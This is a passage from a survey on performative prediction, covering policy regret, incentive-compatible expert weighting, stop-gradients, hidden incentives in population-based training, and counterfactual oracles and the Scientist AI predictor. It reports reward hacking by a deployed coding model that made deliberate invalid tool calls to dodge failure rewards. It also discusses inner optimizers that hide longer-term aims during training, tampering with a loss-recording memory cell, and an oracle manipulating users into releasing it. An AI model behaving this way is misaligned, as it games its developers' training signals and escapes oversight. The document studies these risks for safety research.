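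In the general method, the learner follows one expert in each phase. It sometimes picks the expert at random and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. The phases grow longer as the learner returns to the same expert, so that it can detect slow reactions too. If random picks become rare enough, the learner's long-run average reward is at least as high as the best expert's average over the phases when the learner followed that expert.

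The learner can still earn less than the same expert would have earned from the start. If the opponent never cooperates again after a single defection, a learner that tries defecting once can never get back to 3 points a round. De Farias and Megiddo call such errors "fatal" and point out that in some environments every non-trivial learning algorithm must make them. They therefore define an expert's value as the average reward it can secure from any point onwards, whatever happened before.

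### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, gave the missing comparison a name. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the learner has taken actions x_1 to x_t. Policy regret against fixed actions is

E[ Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

In the second sum, the learner takes action y from the beginning, and the world responds to that history. The last column of the table above shows policy regret in points. Ordinary regret keeps the learner's real history and changes only the current action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. It also considers whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. Always cooperating with tit for tat gives low policy regret but high ordinary regret.

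Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by making every action do badly. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into imposing the maximum loss on every action in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating it does terribly, but its regret stops growing because the competing actions are counted as losing just as much. In their words, it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Demski's gene for toxic gas spreads for a similar reason, since it harms everyone but harms its carriers slightly less.

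Low policy regret would rule this out, but no algorithm can guarantee it against every opponent. For any algorithm, the opponent can choose an action that the algorithm picks in the first round with probability p > 0. It can then set the loss to 0 in the first round and, in every later round, to 1 if the algorithm picked that action first and 0 if it didn't, whatever the algorithm does afterwards. The algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), while playing any other action in every round gives zero loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round. A forecast that sets off a bank run is a mistake of this kind if no later forecast can reverse the damage.

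The result is much better if the opponent's memory is limited. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous k actions, as it does with k = 1 for tit for tat. Arora and colleagues take an algorithm with ordinary regret at most R(J) over J rounds and make it repeat each action for a batch of b > k rounds, treating the average loss of the batch as a single observation. Over T rounds, the policy regret is then at most

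b R(T/b) + kT/b + b

The middle term covers the first k rounds of each batch, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action. If R(J) = √J, k = 1 and T is a million, batches of 100 rounds give a bound of 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 0.02 per round. The learner doesn't have to know k, and with the best batch length the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

### Giving experts credit for their influence

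A forecaster with low policy regret would avoid the bad result against tit for tat, but it would also learn to steer the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the shaky bank's forecaster has two experts. One always announces a 0.963 chance of failure, and the other, a free rider, announces whatever chance of failure results. If the forecaster follows only the free rider, it announces 0.5, the only correct forecast, and loses an average of 0.693 nats per bank. If it follows only the other expert, it loses 0.460.

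A Bayesian mixture of the two moves its weight to the free rider and settles at 0.5. Its ordinary regret never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but its policy regret grows by 0.233 nats with every bank, reaching about 233 nats after another thousand banks.

Now suppose the forecaster announces one expert's forecast at a time and records only that forecast's score. This is bandit feedback, the setting that Arora and colleagues study. The free rider loses its advantage when its own forecast is announced, because no expert is then steering the outcomes. After about 90 banks with each expert, the gap between their average scores is twice its standard error, and the forecaster has good reason to prefer 0.963. Because this bank reacts at once and has no memory, an ordinary bandit algorithm already credits each expert with the outcomes its own forecast brings about, so the forecaster doesn't need batches.

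The premise that all hypotheses face the same outcome therefore fails for a bandit algorithm. If an engineer replaced the weighted average with trials of one hypothesis at a time, perhaps to avoid running every program at each step, this would restore the incentive to steer the outcome, even with the same scoring rule.

### Two kinds of regret for forecasters

The same choice separates two results about "no-regret" forecasters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* compares a forecaster with an ideal expert who knows the chances φ(m) produced by the forecaster's announcement m, but not the outcome. Both are scored on the outcomes that follow the forecaster's announcement, so the ideal expert is a free rider. Its best forecast is φ(m), and under the log score the forecaster's expected regret in each round is KL(φ(m)||m). For a strictly proper scoring rule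 and a continuous response, the paper proves that regret per round vanishes if and only if the average gap between m and φ(m) vanishes. For the log score, it is also enough to keep the forecasts away from 0 and 1, which bounds the scores.

The forecasts don't have to converge. A forecaster who alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 for the newspaper's bank would have no regret, because each forecast becomes correct once announced.

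The paper does not measure regret against the expert who did best in hindsight, because that would always be one who predicted every outcome with certainty and happened to be right. The best expert's score would then be the same whatever happened, so minimizing regret would mean maximizing one's own score, which again rewards steering the outcomes.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, instead compare each forecast's expected loss with the lowest loss that any forecast could achieve once its effects count. A forecaster with vanishing regret in this sense must approach performatively optimal performance. For the shaky bank and the log score, the two kinds of regret per round are:

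| Announced probability | Regret against the ideal expert | Performative regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.233 |
| 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| 0.9 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.963 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.164 | 0.046 |

No announcement has zero regret in both senses. Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that methods that converge to stable forecasts, as retraining often does, generally do not meet their standard.

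Their algorithm also shows how efficiently a learner could find the steering forecast. After an announcement, the learner sees the outcomes and not just its own loss, so it can calculate how any other forecast would have scored on them. If it also knows a limit on how fast the chances change with the forecast, it can bound the loss of forecasts it has never made. Suppose it has announced 0.5, seen half the banks fail, and knows that the slope of φ is at most 0.2. Announcing 0.9 could then raise the chance of failure to at most 0.58, so its expected squared error would be at least 0.346. The error at 0.5 is only 0.25, so the learner can discard 0.9 without trying it. With a slope of up to 0.8, the error at 0.9 could be as low as 0.154, and the learner would have to try it or a forecast nearby. The number of experiments it needs therefore depends mainly on how strongly the chances respond to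 the forecast.

### Experts who want weight

The experts discussed so far have been fixed programs. If an expert is a person, or one of Kosoy's hypothetical agents inside a predictor, it may choose its forecast to gain influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of pollsters whom the website FiveThirtyEight rates publicly and weights by past performance. A pollster with a low rating can lose business.

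Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied experts who choose their reports to maximize the weight a decision maker gives them after seeing the outcome. The best report depends on exactly what the expert maximizes, even if nobody can influence the event.

Suppose the expert has weight w, believes the event has probability q and reports p. The other experts' average forecast is r, so the mixture announces m = wp + (1 − w)r. Bayes' rule multiplies the expert's weight by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The expected change in the logarithm of its weight is

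q ln(p/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

A very small expert barely affects m, so it can only improve its own log score, and the best report is q. But suppose it wants the highest expected weight instead. Its expected multiplier is

q p/r + (1 − q)(1 − p)/(1 − r)

if m is close to r. This is a straight line in p, so the best report is at one end: 1 if q is above r, and 0 if it is below. With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, honesty multiplies the expert's expected weight by 1.04 and a forecast of 1 multiplies it by 1.2. After five such rounds the exaggerating expert's expected weight is about 2.5 times what it was, but there is a 92 percent chance that it has no weight at all. A gambler who bets everything each time to maximize expected winnings faces the same prospect.

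A large expert has another reason to misreport. Its log weight changes by its own score minus the mixture's, and its honest forecast improves the mixture's score as well. By shading its report towards its rivals', it makes the mixture worse at little cost to itself. Setting the slope to zero gives the best report for log weight:

odds(p) × odds(m) = odds(q) × odds(r)

where odds(x) = x/(1 − x). For an expert who believes 0.8 while the others average 0.4, the best reports are:

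| Expert's weight | Report that maximizes expected log weight | Report that maximizes expected weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

An expert with a weight of 0.5 can raise its expected gain in log weight from 0.092 to 0.112 nats by shading its report to 0.69. The mixture's forecast is then 0.545, instead of the 0.6 that an honest report would have given.

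These motives do not change which forecasts Bayes' rule favors in the long run. If another expert honestly forecasts 0.8, an expert that reports 0.69 loses an average of KL(0.8||0.69) ≈ 0.031 nats a round relative to the honest one. An expert that cared about its log odds against the others, instead of its log weight, would do best to forecast honestly at any weight, because the mixture's score cancels out of the ratio.

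### Rules that keep experts honest

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert maximizes its expected weight before rescaling. They show that honesty is then optimal if and only if the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by the probability p_i(y), which is not a proper scoring rule, although its logarithm is.

One of their examples multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η|p − y|, where p is the expert's reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They consider learning rates η below one half, but with η = 1 this factor is p_i(y). Two equally weighted experts believe the event has probability 0.49 and 1, respectively. To maximize their expected weights, the experts report 0 and 1. The learner sees a tie, although the experts' beliefs average about 0.75.

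Replacing the absolute error with the squared error makes honesty optimal, even for groups of experts who collude to raise their total expected weight. A learner who cares about absolute error can still do badly, however. When the learner must answer yes or no, the usual guarantee with honest experts is about twice the best expert's loss. With selfish experts, the standard rule's loss can be four times that of the best expert's true beliefs. A rule that rewards honesty reduces this factor to about 3.4, and the paper proves that no honest rule of this type can reach 2.

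Freeman and colleagues object that an expert's influence depends on relative weight, since doubling everyone's weight leaves the forecast unchanged. If experts care about their share of the total weight, even squared error doesn't ensure that they report what they believe. Suppose an expert believes 0.5 and two equally weighted rivals both report 0. If the learner multiplies each weight by 1 minus 0.3 times the squared error and then rescales the weights, the expert does best by reporting about 0.52. This is because, after rescaling, a given gain in weight raises the expert's share more when the rivals have done badly.

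Their solution updates the share directly:

new w_i = w_i × (1 − η × (loss of i − weighted average loss))

The shares still add up to 1 without rescaling, and each share is linear in the expert's own loss. An expert who wants the largest expected share in the next round should therefore minimize its expected loss, and under a proper loss it does that by reporting honestly. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also builds on linear updates. The regret guarantee is weaker, however. Freeman and colleagues prove a bound of 2√(T ln N), while Hedge can keep regret to the order of ln N for the squared error. On data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, their method still did almost as well as the usual ones.

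An expert may also care about its share many rounds ahead. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, gave the first no-regret method that keeps such experts exactly truthful. For each past round, the method picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises from 1/2 for a perfect forecast to 3/4 for the worst one. It follows the expert with the fewest points, then repeats all these random draws before the next round. An honest forecast minimizes the expert's chance of a penalty point, so it is the best choice whichever future round the expert cares about, as long as the expert regards the rounds as independent. With N experts and T rounds, the regret grows roughly as √(TN).

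None of these methods accounts for an expert who can affect the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers, like Komiyama and colleagues, assume an opponent who fixes everything in advance. Freeman and colleagues allow arbitrary sequences, but their definition of honesty assumes that an expert's belief about the outcome doesn't depend on what the expert reports. Work that lets experts affect the outcome mostly concerns single decisions or markets. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers advisers with a stake in the decision, such as members of a hiring committee. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who can both trade on a vote and sway it.

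The shaky bank example shows how an honest expert's incentives change when its forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.8 wants to maximize its log odds against rivals who always forecast 0.5. If the chance of failure were fixed, the expert would report that chance. Because the bank reacts to the forecast, the expert does best by reporting about 0.88, which makes the chance of failure 0.74 and gains the expert 0.054 nats per bank. If the rivals are free riders instead, the expert does best by being accurate too.

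## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

The experts and hypotheses so far were separate forecasters whose records a learner could compare. A neural network is a single forecaster with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes slightly after each outcome. Like the lone forecaster that announces 0.96 for the shaky bank, it has no rival to share the benefit of steering. But ordinary training does not lead to 0.96, because the usual update leaves out the forecast's effect on the outcome.

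### The missing term

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the score on a case, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score. The outcome has already happened by then, so the calculation treats it as a constant. Under the log score, the slope with respect to the forecast m is 1/m if the bank failed and −1/(1 − m) if it survived, and neither expression contains the response function.

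To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the forecast m is the only parameter and each step is 0.01 times the slope. If the announced forecast is 0.7, the bank's chance of failure is 0.66. A failure raises the forecast by 0.0143 and a survival lowers it by 0.0333, so on average the forecast falls by 0.0019. Including the forecast's effect on the bank would add the term φ′(m) ln(m/(1 − m)), here equal to 0.678, to the slope. With the same 0.01 multiplier, the forecast would then rise by 0.0049 on average.

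| Announced m | Average slope with the outcome held constant | Influence term | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.19 | +0.68 | +0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.89 | +1.76 | +0.87 |
| 0.963 | −2.60 | +2.61 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | −9.90 | +3.68 | −6.22 |

Without the influence term, average steps of this size move a forecast from 0.7 to 0.51 in about 360 steps, and eventually to 0.5. With it, the forecast reaches 0.95 in about 36 steps and settles at 0.963.

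Machine-learning software has an operation called a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant when computing gradients. Training on observed outcomes automatically has the same effect on the outcome probabilities. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe the difference between using and not using a stop-gradient as taking the gradient inside or outside the expectation. Taking it inside averages the gradients of the scores with the probabilities held fixed, which leads to self-consistent forecasts. Taking it outside gives the gradient of the average score, including the forecast's effect on the probabilities, and leads to performatively optimal forecasts.

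Small gradient steps converge to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the slope of φ at that forecast is below 1. For the newspaper's bank, this condition again excludes 0.6. Small steps can also converge where full retraining can't. If φ(m) = 1 − m, full retraining from 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, while small steps converge to 0.5.

The influence term returns once a learner compares the scores that different announcements earned. Announcing 0.71 about the shaky bank earns 0.0097 nats more on average than announcing 0.69, and dividing that gain by the 0.02 difference between the announcements gives 0.49, the full slope. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, estimate slopes this way, by trying varied outputs and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that learning an expected score for each forecast and then choosing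 the forecast with the highest score also brings back the influence term. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) estimates the missing term on purpose, after a few ordinary steps that provide data on how the world responds.

Even ordinary retraining shows how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes whose average is a stable part plus β times the forecast. For the shaky bank, the stable part is 0.1 and β is 0.8. Starting from a forecast of 0.9, two rounds of retraining give 0.82 and then 0.756. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and this ratio is β. The self-consistent forecast is therefore 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Hardt uses this calculation to skip the remaining rounds of retraining. Someone who wanted to steer the bank could use the same β to find 0.963.

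### Free riders inside one network

The update also leaves out an answer's effect on later cases, but a network could still learn to spoil one answer and do better on the next if the same parameters affect both. Demski's *Partial Agency* addresses this possibility, arguing that patterns inside a network free-ride on one another.

Suppose again that the government guarantees deposits whenever the announced probability of failure exceeds 0.7. The network announces 0.75 for this month's bank, which then has a 0.7 chance of failing, so the average slope on that forecast is −0.27. The network also gives next month's guaranteed bank a 0.9 chance of survival, though the true chance is 0.99, so the slope on that forecast is +1. If separate parameters control the two forecasts, training lowers this month's and raises next month's, and the announced probability of failure soon drops below 0.7. But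 if one parameter adds the same amount to both forecasts, its slope is the sum, +0.73. Training then increases the parameter, and the forecast for this month's bank overstates the risk of failure even more.

If other parts of the network also learn that guaranteed banks survive, they raise the second forecast and leave less error for the shared parameter to correct. Once that forecast passes about 0.986, the sum turns negative and training weakens the shared parameter. A free rider in a mixture takes weight from the manipulator, whereas one in a network reduces the error that led training to strengthen the manipulator.

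Demski warned that the argument does not rule out inner optimizers, parts of a trained network that search for outputs that serve some goal. If one such structure produces most of the answers, nearly all the gradients run through it, and few other patterns contain enough information about its strategy to exploit the results. In the example, no other part would raise the second forecast, so the shared parameter would grow for longer. An inner optimizer with longer-term aims might also give accurate, short-sighted answers throughout training, in which case there would be no error for training to correct.

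In 2020 Demski sketched a further danger based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network works mainly through a few sub-networks that were promising from the start. If training mostly strengthens or weakens whole sub-networks, a manipulative one could occasionally give bad answers and still be the best overall. It could also arrange situations that competing sub-networks predict badly, as the hypothesis that spread a rumor through the diagnostic log did.

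### Tampering with the current score

Wei Dai's objection about an overwritten memory cell is harder to answer in this way, because the tampering improves the score on the current case, so a model would not have to sacrifice one answer for a later one. Training would not have to reward tampering at first either. A model could acquire the goal of a low recorded loss, pursue it by answering well, and start to tamper only when it became capable enough.

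A commenter disputed the reply that training tends to produce simpler goals, arguing that with varied data and enough further training, a model with a simpler goal would score worse than one that cared about the memory cell itself. Another described how a model that starts with the intended goal of giving accurate answers might change. It learns that a certain memory cell always holds the same value as the accurate answer, and gradually comes to aim for the value in the cell instead. If training continues, labeling errors favor this change, because the cell matches the recorded answer even when that answer is wrong.

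Demski agreed that ignoring later cases is not enough to ensure that a learner only fits its beliefs to the world, though it helps a lot. The stop-gradient specifies which effects the update counts, but it does not determine what goals the resulting network has.

### A test for hidden incentives

The protection also depends on the rest of the training procedure, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed with deliberately simple tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not pick up the rewarded behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A hidden incentive still exists, and changing the algorithm can reveal it.

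In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but makes the next round easier by removing the randomness from the other number.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

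| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent is supposed to consider only the current round, so it passes the test by defecting.

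Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects learners by their results. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed both tests, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged.

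This happened because each learner's past behavior shaped its own environment. Steady cooperators therefore outscored steady defectors, and the outer loop copied the cooperators. Hypotheses in a mixture would have shared the benefit.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, so that each inherits the situation another learner left behind. If a fraction c of the learners cooperate, a cooperator's average reward becomes −(1 − c) and a defector's becomes c − 1/2. Defectors then earn 1/2 more than cooperators at every value of c, because they free-ride on others' cooperation. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to near its original level. The main exception was a population of 10 with replacement after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

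Control experiments separated two causes of cooperation. With a policy-gradient method as the outer loop, agents cooperated when it maximized the total reward over several steps, but not when it counted only one step. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action and usually takes the better one, could fail without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, although it was set to value only immediate rewards. An agent that tends to repeat its moves mostly compares defection after defection, worth −1/2, with cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, so it rates cooperation higher. The agents in these runs started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. Context swapping also prevented the failures.

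The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed the mix of users faster and their interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below.

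Context swapping did not reduce the drift here. The copies of the simulated audience became less alike, so a recommender that suited one might not suit the next. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how easily real audiences change. But it does show that context swapping, which works when environments stay similar, can fail once learners have changed them.

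### Choosing models by their results

Treutlein and Hudson later made the same point about searches over training settings. A search that scores each setting by the total loss during a run will select settings that produce learners that steer the data they predict, even if every update in the run has a stop-gradient.

Companies run a comparable outer loop when they choose between versions of a model with an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users and compares the results. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how such a test can favor the worse model. Two models each give a usable answer to 90 percent of routine writing requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. The new model's routine answers are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next. In the second round, eight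 ninths of the new model's requests are difficult, compared with one ninth of the old model's. Over both rounds, the old model succeeds 86.7 percent of the time and the new one 81.1 percent.

In the second round, the new model trails by 11.1 percentage points. It would have led by 4.4 on the old model's mix of requests, but the change in the mix lowers its result by 15.6. If both models had been given the same stored requests, the new model would have ranked first. Li notes that a model could raise its success rate by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, without answering any kind of request better. These figures come from a worked example, so they do not show how often real A/B tests go wrong. But a company that keeps the winner of each test does what population-based training does, with two learners that each influence their own users. This would violate the design requirement that deployment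 results never influence which predictor comes next.

### Training on users' reactions

Reinforcement learning on users' reactions rewards influence more directly, because it scores each answer by the reaction that follows. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that researchers increasingly collect feedback from deployed models for training. The software company Cursor does this with its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

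Through the same process, Composer also learned to influence which of its failures counted. The engineers had been discarding every example in which it made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

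This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since the behavior appeared in a product that people were using. It concerns the selection of training data more than changes in the users. A hypothesis in a mixture can't select which outcomes it is scored on, because Bayes' rule scores it on all of them. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because they complain when a model doesn't help them. Complaints are less effective when users can't see whether the model has succeeded.

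*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested that situation with small language models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted between two weeks and a year. In a customer-service test, one judge was a separate, fixed model that read the customers' reactions. It read them correctly, but the customers could not see whether the model being trained had completed their requests, so 80 percent of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which a customer had thanked that model.

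In a shopping test, an earlier version of the judge labeled polite resignation as success, and three of five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and for two weeks four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. Those runs then got worse because they had few lessons, although the lessons stayed accurate. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81).

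Kongsilp did not show that the models learned to seek thanks. But training on accepted attempts makes whatever led to acceptance more likely, including answers that only sound helpful. Even if each nightly update is ordinary supervised learning, with the outcome held constant, the procedure as a whole can still reward influence by how it selects examples. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains models on users' next messages, acknowledges a related weakness: the method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

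Some training methods deliberately give actions credit for rewards in later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) lets an agent attempt the same task several times and adds discounted rewards from later attempts to the value of each earlier action. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that lowers reward by 0.2 now and raises it by 0.5 in the next attempt is worth 0.25. This encourages the agent to explore. The agent keeps its written reflection on earlier attempts, but the environment resets to the same state each time. If changes to the environment persisted, the same rule would also reward changes that made later attempts easier.

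A model's outputs can change its later training data even when the model isn't rewarded for steering that data. In consistency training, for example, a model learns from labels derived from its own outputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that scores for complying with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers checked whether the labeling method was picking the more harmful of several candidate answers and found little sign of it. They attribute the rise mainly to a difference between the labels as a whole and the model's original outputs, so comparing candidates for the same prompt would have missed most of the change.

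## Predictors designed to have no stake in outcomes

One way to stop a predictor from benefiting by its influence is to score it only when nobody has seen its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it cares only about its reward, and that at least one possible answer would manipulate its users into releasing it.

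### Scoring the answers nobody saw

After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. On every other occasion the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If erasures have probability ε, the expected reward for announcing m is

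ε × S(m, q₀)

where q₀ is the chance of the event when nobody sees the forecast. The announcement cannot change q₀, so the best announcement is q₀ itself.

The shaky bank's response function doesn't cover the case where nobody announces a forecast. Suppose the bank's chance of failing in that case is 0.3. A lone forecaster scored on every outcome would announce 0.96, but one scored only on answers that are kept hidden would announce 0.3.

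A mixture could use the same device by updating its weights only on hidden rounds. This would help against self-fulfilling forecasts, which free riders cannot counter. At the bank where depositors panic when the forecast exceeds 0.55, a hypothesis that always forecasts 0.9 gains weight once it can cause a panic. A hidden forecast can't cause one, so on hidden rounds the hypothesis loses 0.511 nats per round to hypotheses that forecast 0.5. Side channels such as the diagnostic log would also have to be hidden on those rounds. Otherwise, a program that spreads a rumor through the log and predicts the result would gain as much per update as before.

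Hiding answers also lets a hypothesis with a goal other than gaining weight make more false forecasts. If only one round in a hundred has its answer revealed, a false forecast reduces the hypothesis's lead by a hundredth as much on average. The hypothesis with a lead of 9.26 nats could then forecast 99 percent for a 1 percent event about 200 times, instead of about twice. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle has no such goal, because they assume that it pursues only its reward.

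The scheme also requires the automated system to find out the right answer without human help and to resist manipulation. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. If two oracles both give 0.9 for the bank with the 0.55 threshold and only one answer is hidden, depositors can still read the other and panic, which makes the hidden answer correct.

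### An answer about a different world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25 in steps of 1. If people saw a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of its hidden profit plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, if the network publishes a prediction of 6 for a company whose hidden profit is 6, the company earns 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. Once the network has learned the hidden profits perfectly, its published predictions are too low by 30 percent of those profits, a root-mean-square error of about 4.4.

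Heitzig objects to such questions because a person who asks how likely an event is, supposing nobody reads the answer, makes the supposition false by reading it. In the bank example, the counterfactual answer is 0.3, but after depositors read it the chance of failure is 0.34. The gap is small here because 0.3 is close to what the bank does anyway, but a stronger response from depositors could make it much larger.

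The objection is right about forecasts but weaker about warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to become self-negating. For the regulator who rescues any bank with an announced failure probability of at least 0.5, no announcement is correct. But if a bank would fail without an announcement, the counterfactual answer is certain failure, and the regulator who reads it rescues the bank. The paper also moves the erasures into the machine's planning model, so that no real answer has to be hidden, but the model must then correctly predict what would happen without the answer.

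Another kind of counterfactual question avoids Heitzig's objection. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest asking during training how likely an event would be if the predictor output q, for many values of q. For the shaky bank, the correct replies give the whole response function, including the point that describes the reader's actual situation. They say that getting accurate replies is an open problem.

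### The Scientist AI predictor

These questions arise within a larger design called Scientist AI, from LawZero, whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues formalize it in their 2026 paper. The design's central part is a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

A step called contextualization first turns each training record into either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a communication act, which records that a certain source said something. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "this society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for this record, and these must include the claim itself. The predictor therefore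 has to assign a probability to the Earth being flat, separately from the probability that somebody would say so.

The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior P₀ over causal models, which are programs that describe how each variable depends on others, with more weight on shorter ones. Conditioning on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

The training objective J is zero when the predictor agrees with Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. Pₙ is close to a universal mixture, but the predictor is a neural network that approximates it. During a training run, the dataset stays fixed, and nobody uses the effects of the predictor's answers on the world to choose between versions of the network. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predictor "disinterested". They call an answer honest if the prior, the data and the class of models determine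 it regardless of its effects, so an honest answer can still be wrong.

### Outputs as interventions

A predictor that models the world must also model its own announcements, and it can do this in two ways. Suppose half of all banks are sound, with a 0.1 chance of failing, and half are weak, with a 0.9 chance. Depositors ignore forecasts. Past forecasters inspected each bank's books and announced 0.1 or 0.9 accordingly. A new predictor knows nothing about a particular bank.

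If the predictor treats its own output as evidence, it reasons from the records that banks with an announcement of 0.9 are weak. An output of 0.9 then seems to confirm itself, and so does an output of 0.1. Both are mistakes, since the predictor has not seen the books and the right answer is 0.5. If it treats the output as an intervention, it supposes that something set the number to 0.9 regardless of the books:

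P(failure | do(output = 0.9)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

If an announcement of 0.9 also frightened depositors and raised both kinds of bank's chance of failing by 0.05, the answer would be 0.55. Treating the announcement as an intervention includes its real effects but doesn't count it as evidence about the bank's books. Pedro Ortega and colleagues introduced a training method of this kind in 2021 to stop a sequence model from treating its own outputs as evidence about the world, as Heitzig explains.

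Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer such questions correctly, and interventions must change only its beliefs about the future. They also require that no learning signal flow back through the deployed output. To teach the predictor about real effects, they suggest creating small, harmless cases in which a forecast changes an outcome, and adding the results to the data.

This removes a difficulty that mixtures face, because each question states the announcement and the predictor no longer has to work it out before forecasting the result. Even for the regulator's banks, "the bank fails if the announcement is below 0.5 and survives otherwise" becomes a valid hypothesis. The posterior is then well defined whether or not a self-consistent forecast exists, but another part of the system has to decide what to announce.

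### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues informally require that training never reward a predictor for what its deployment causes, though the predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. They also give a formal version of the requirement, based on symmetry.

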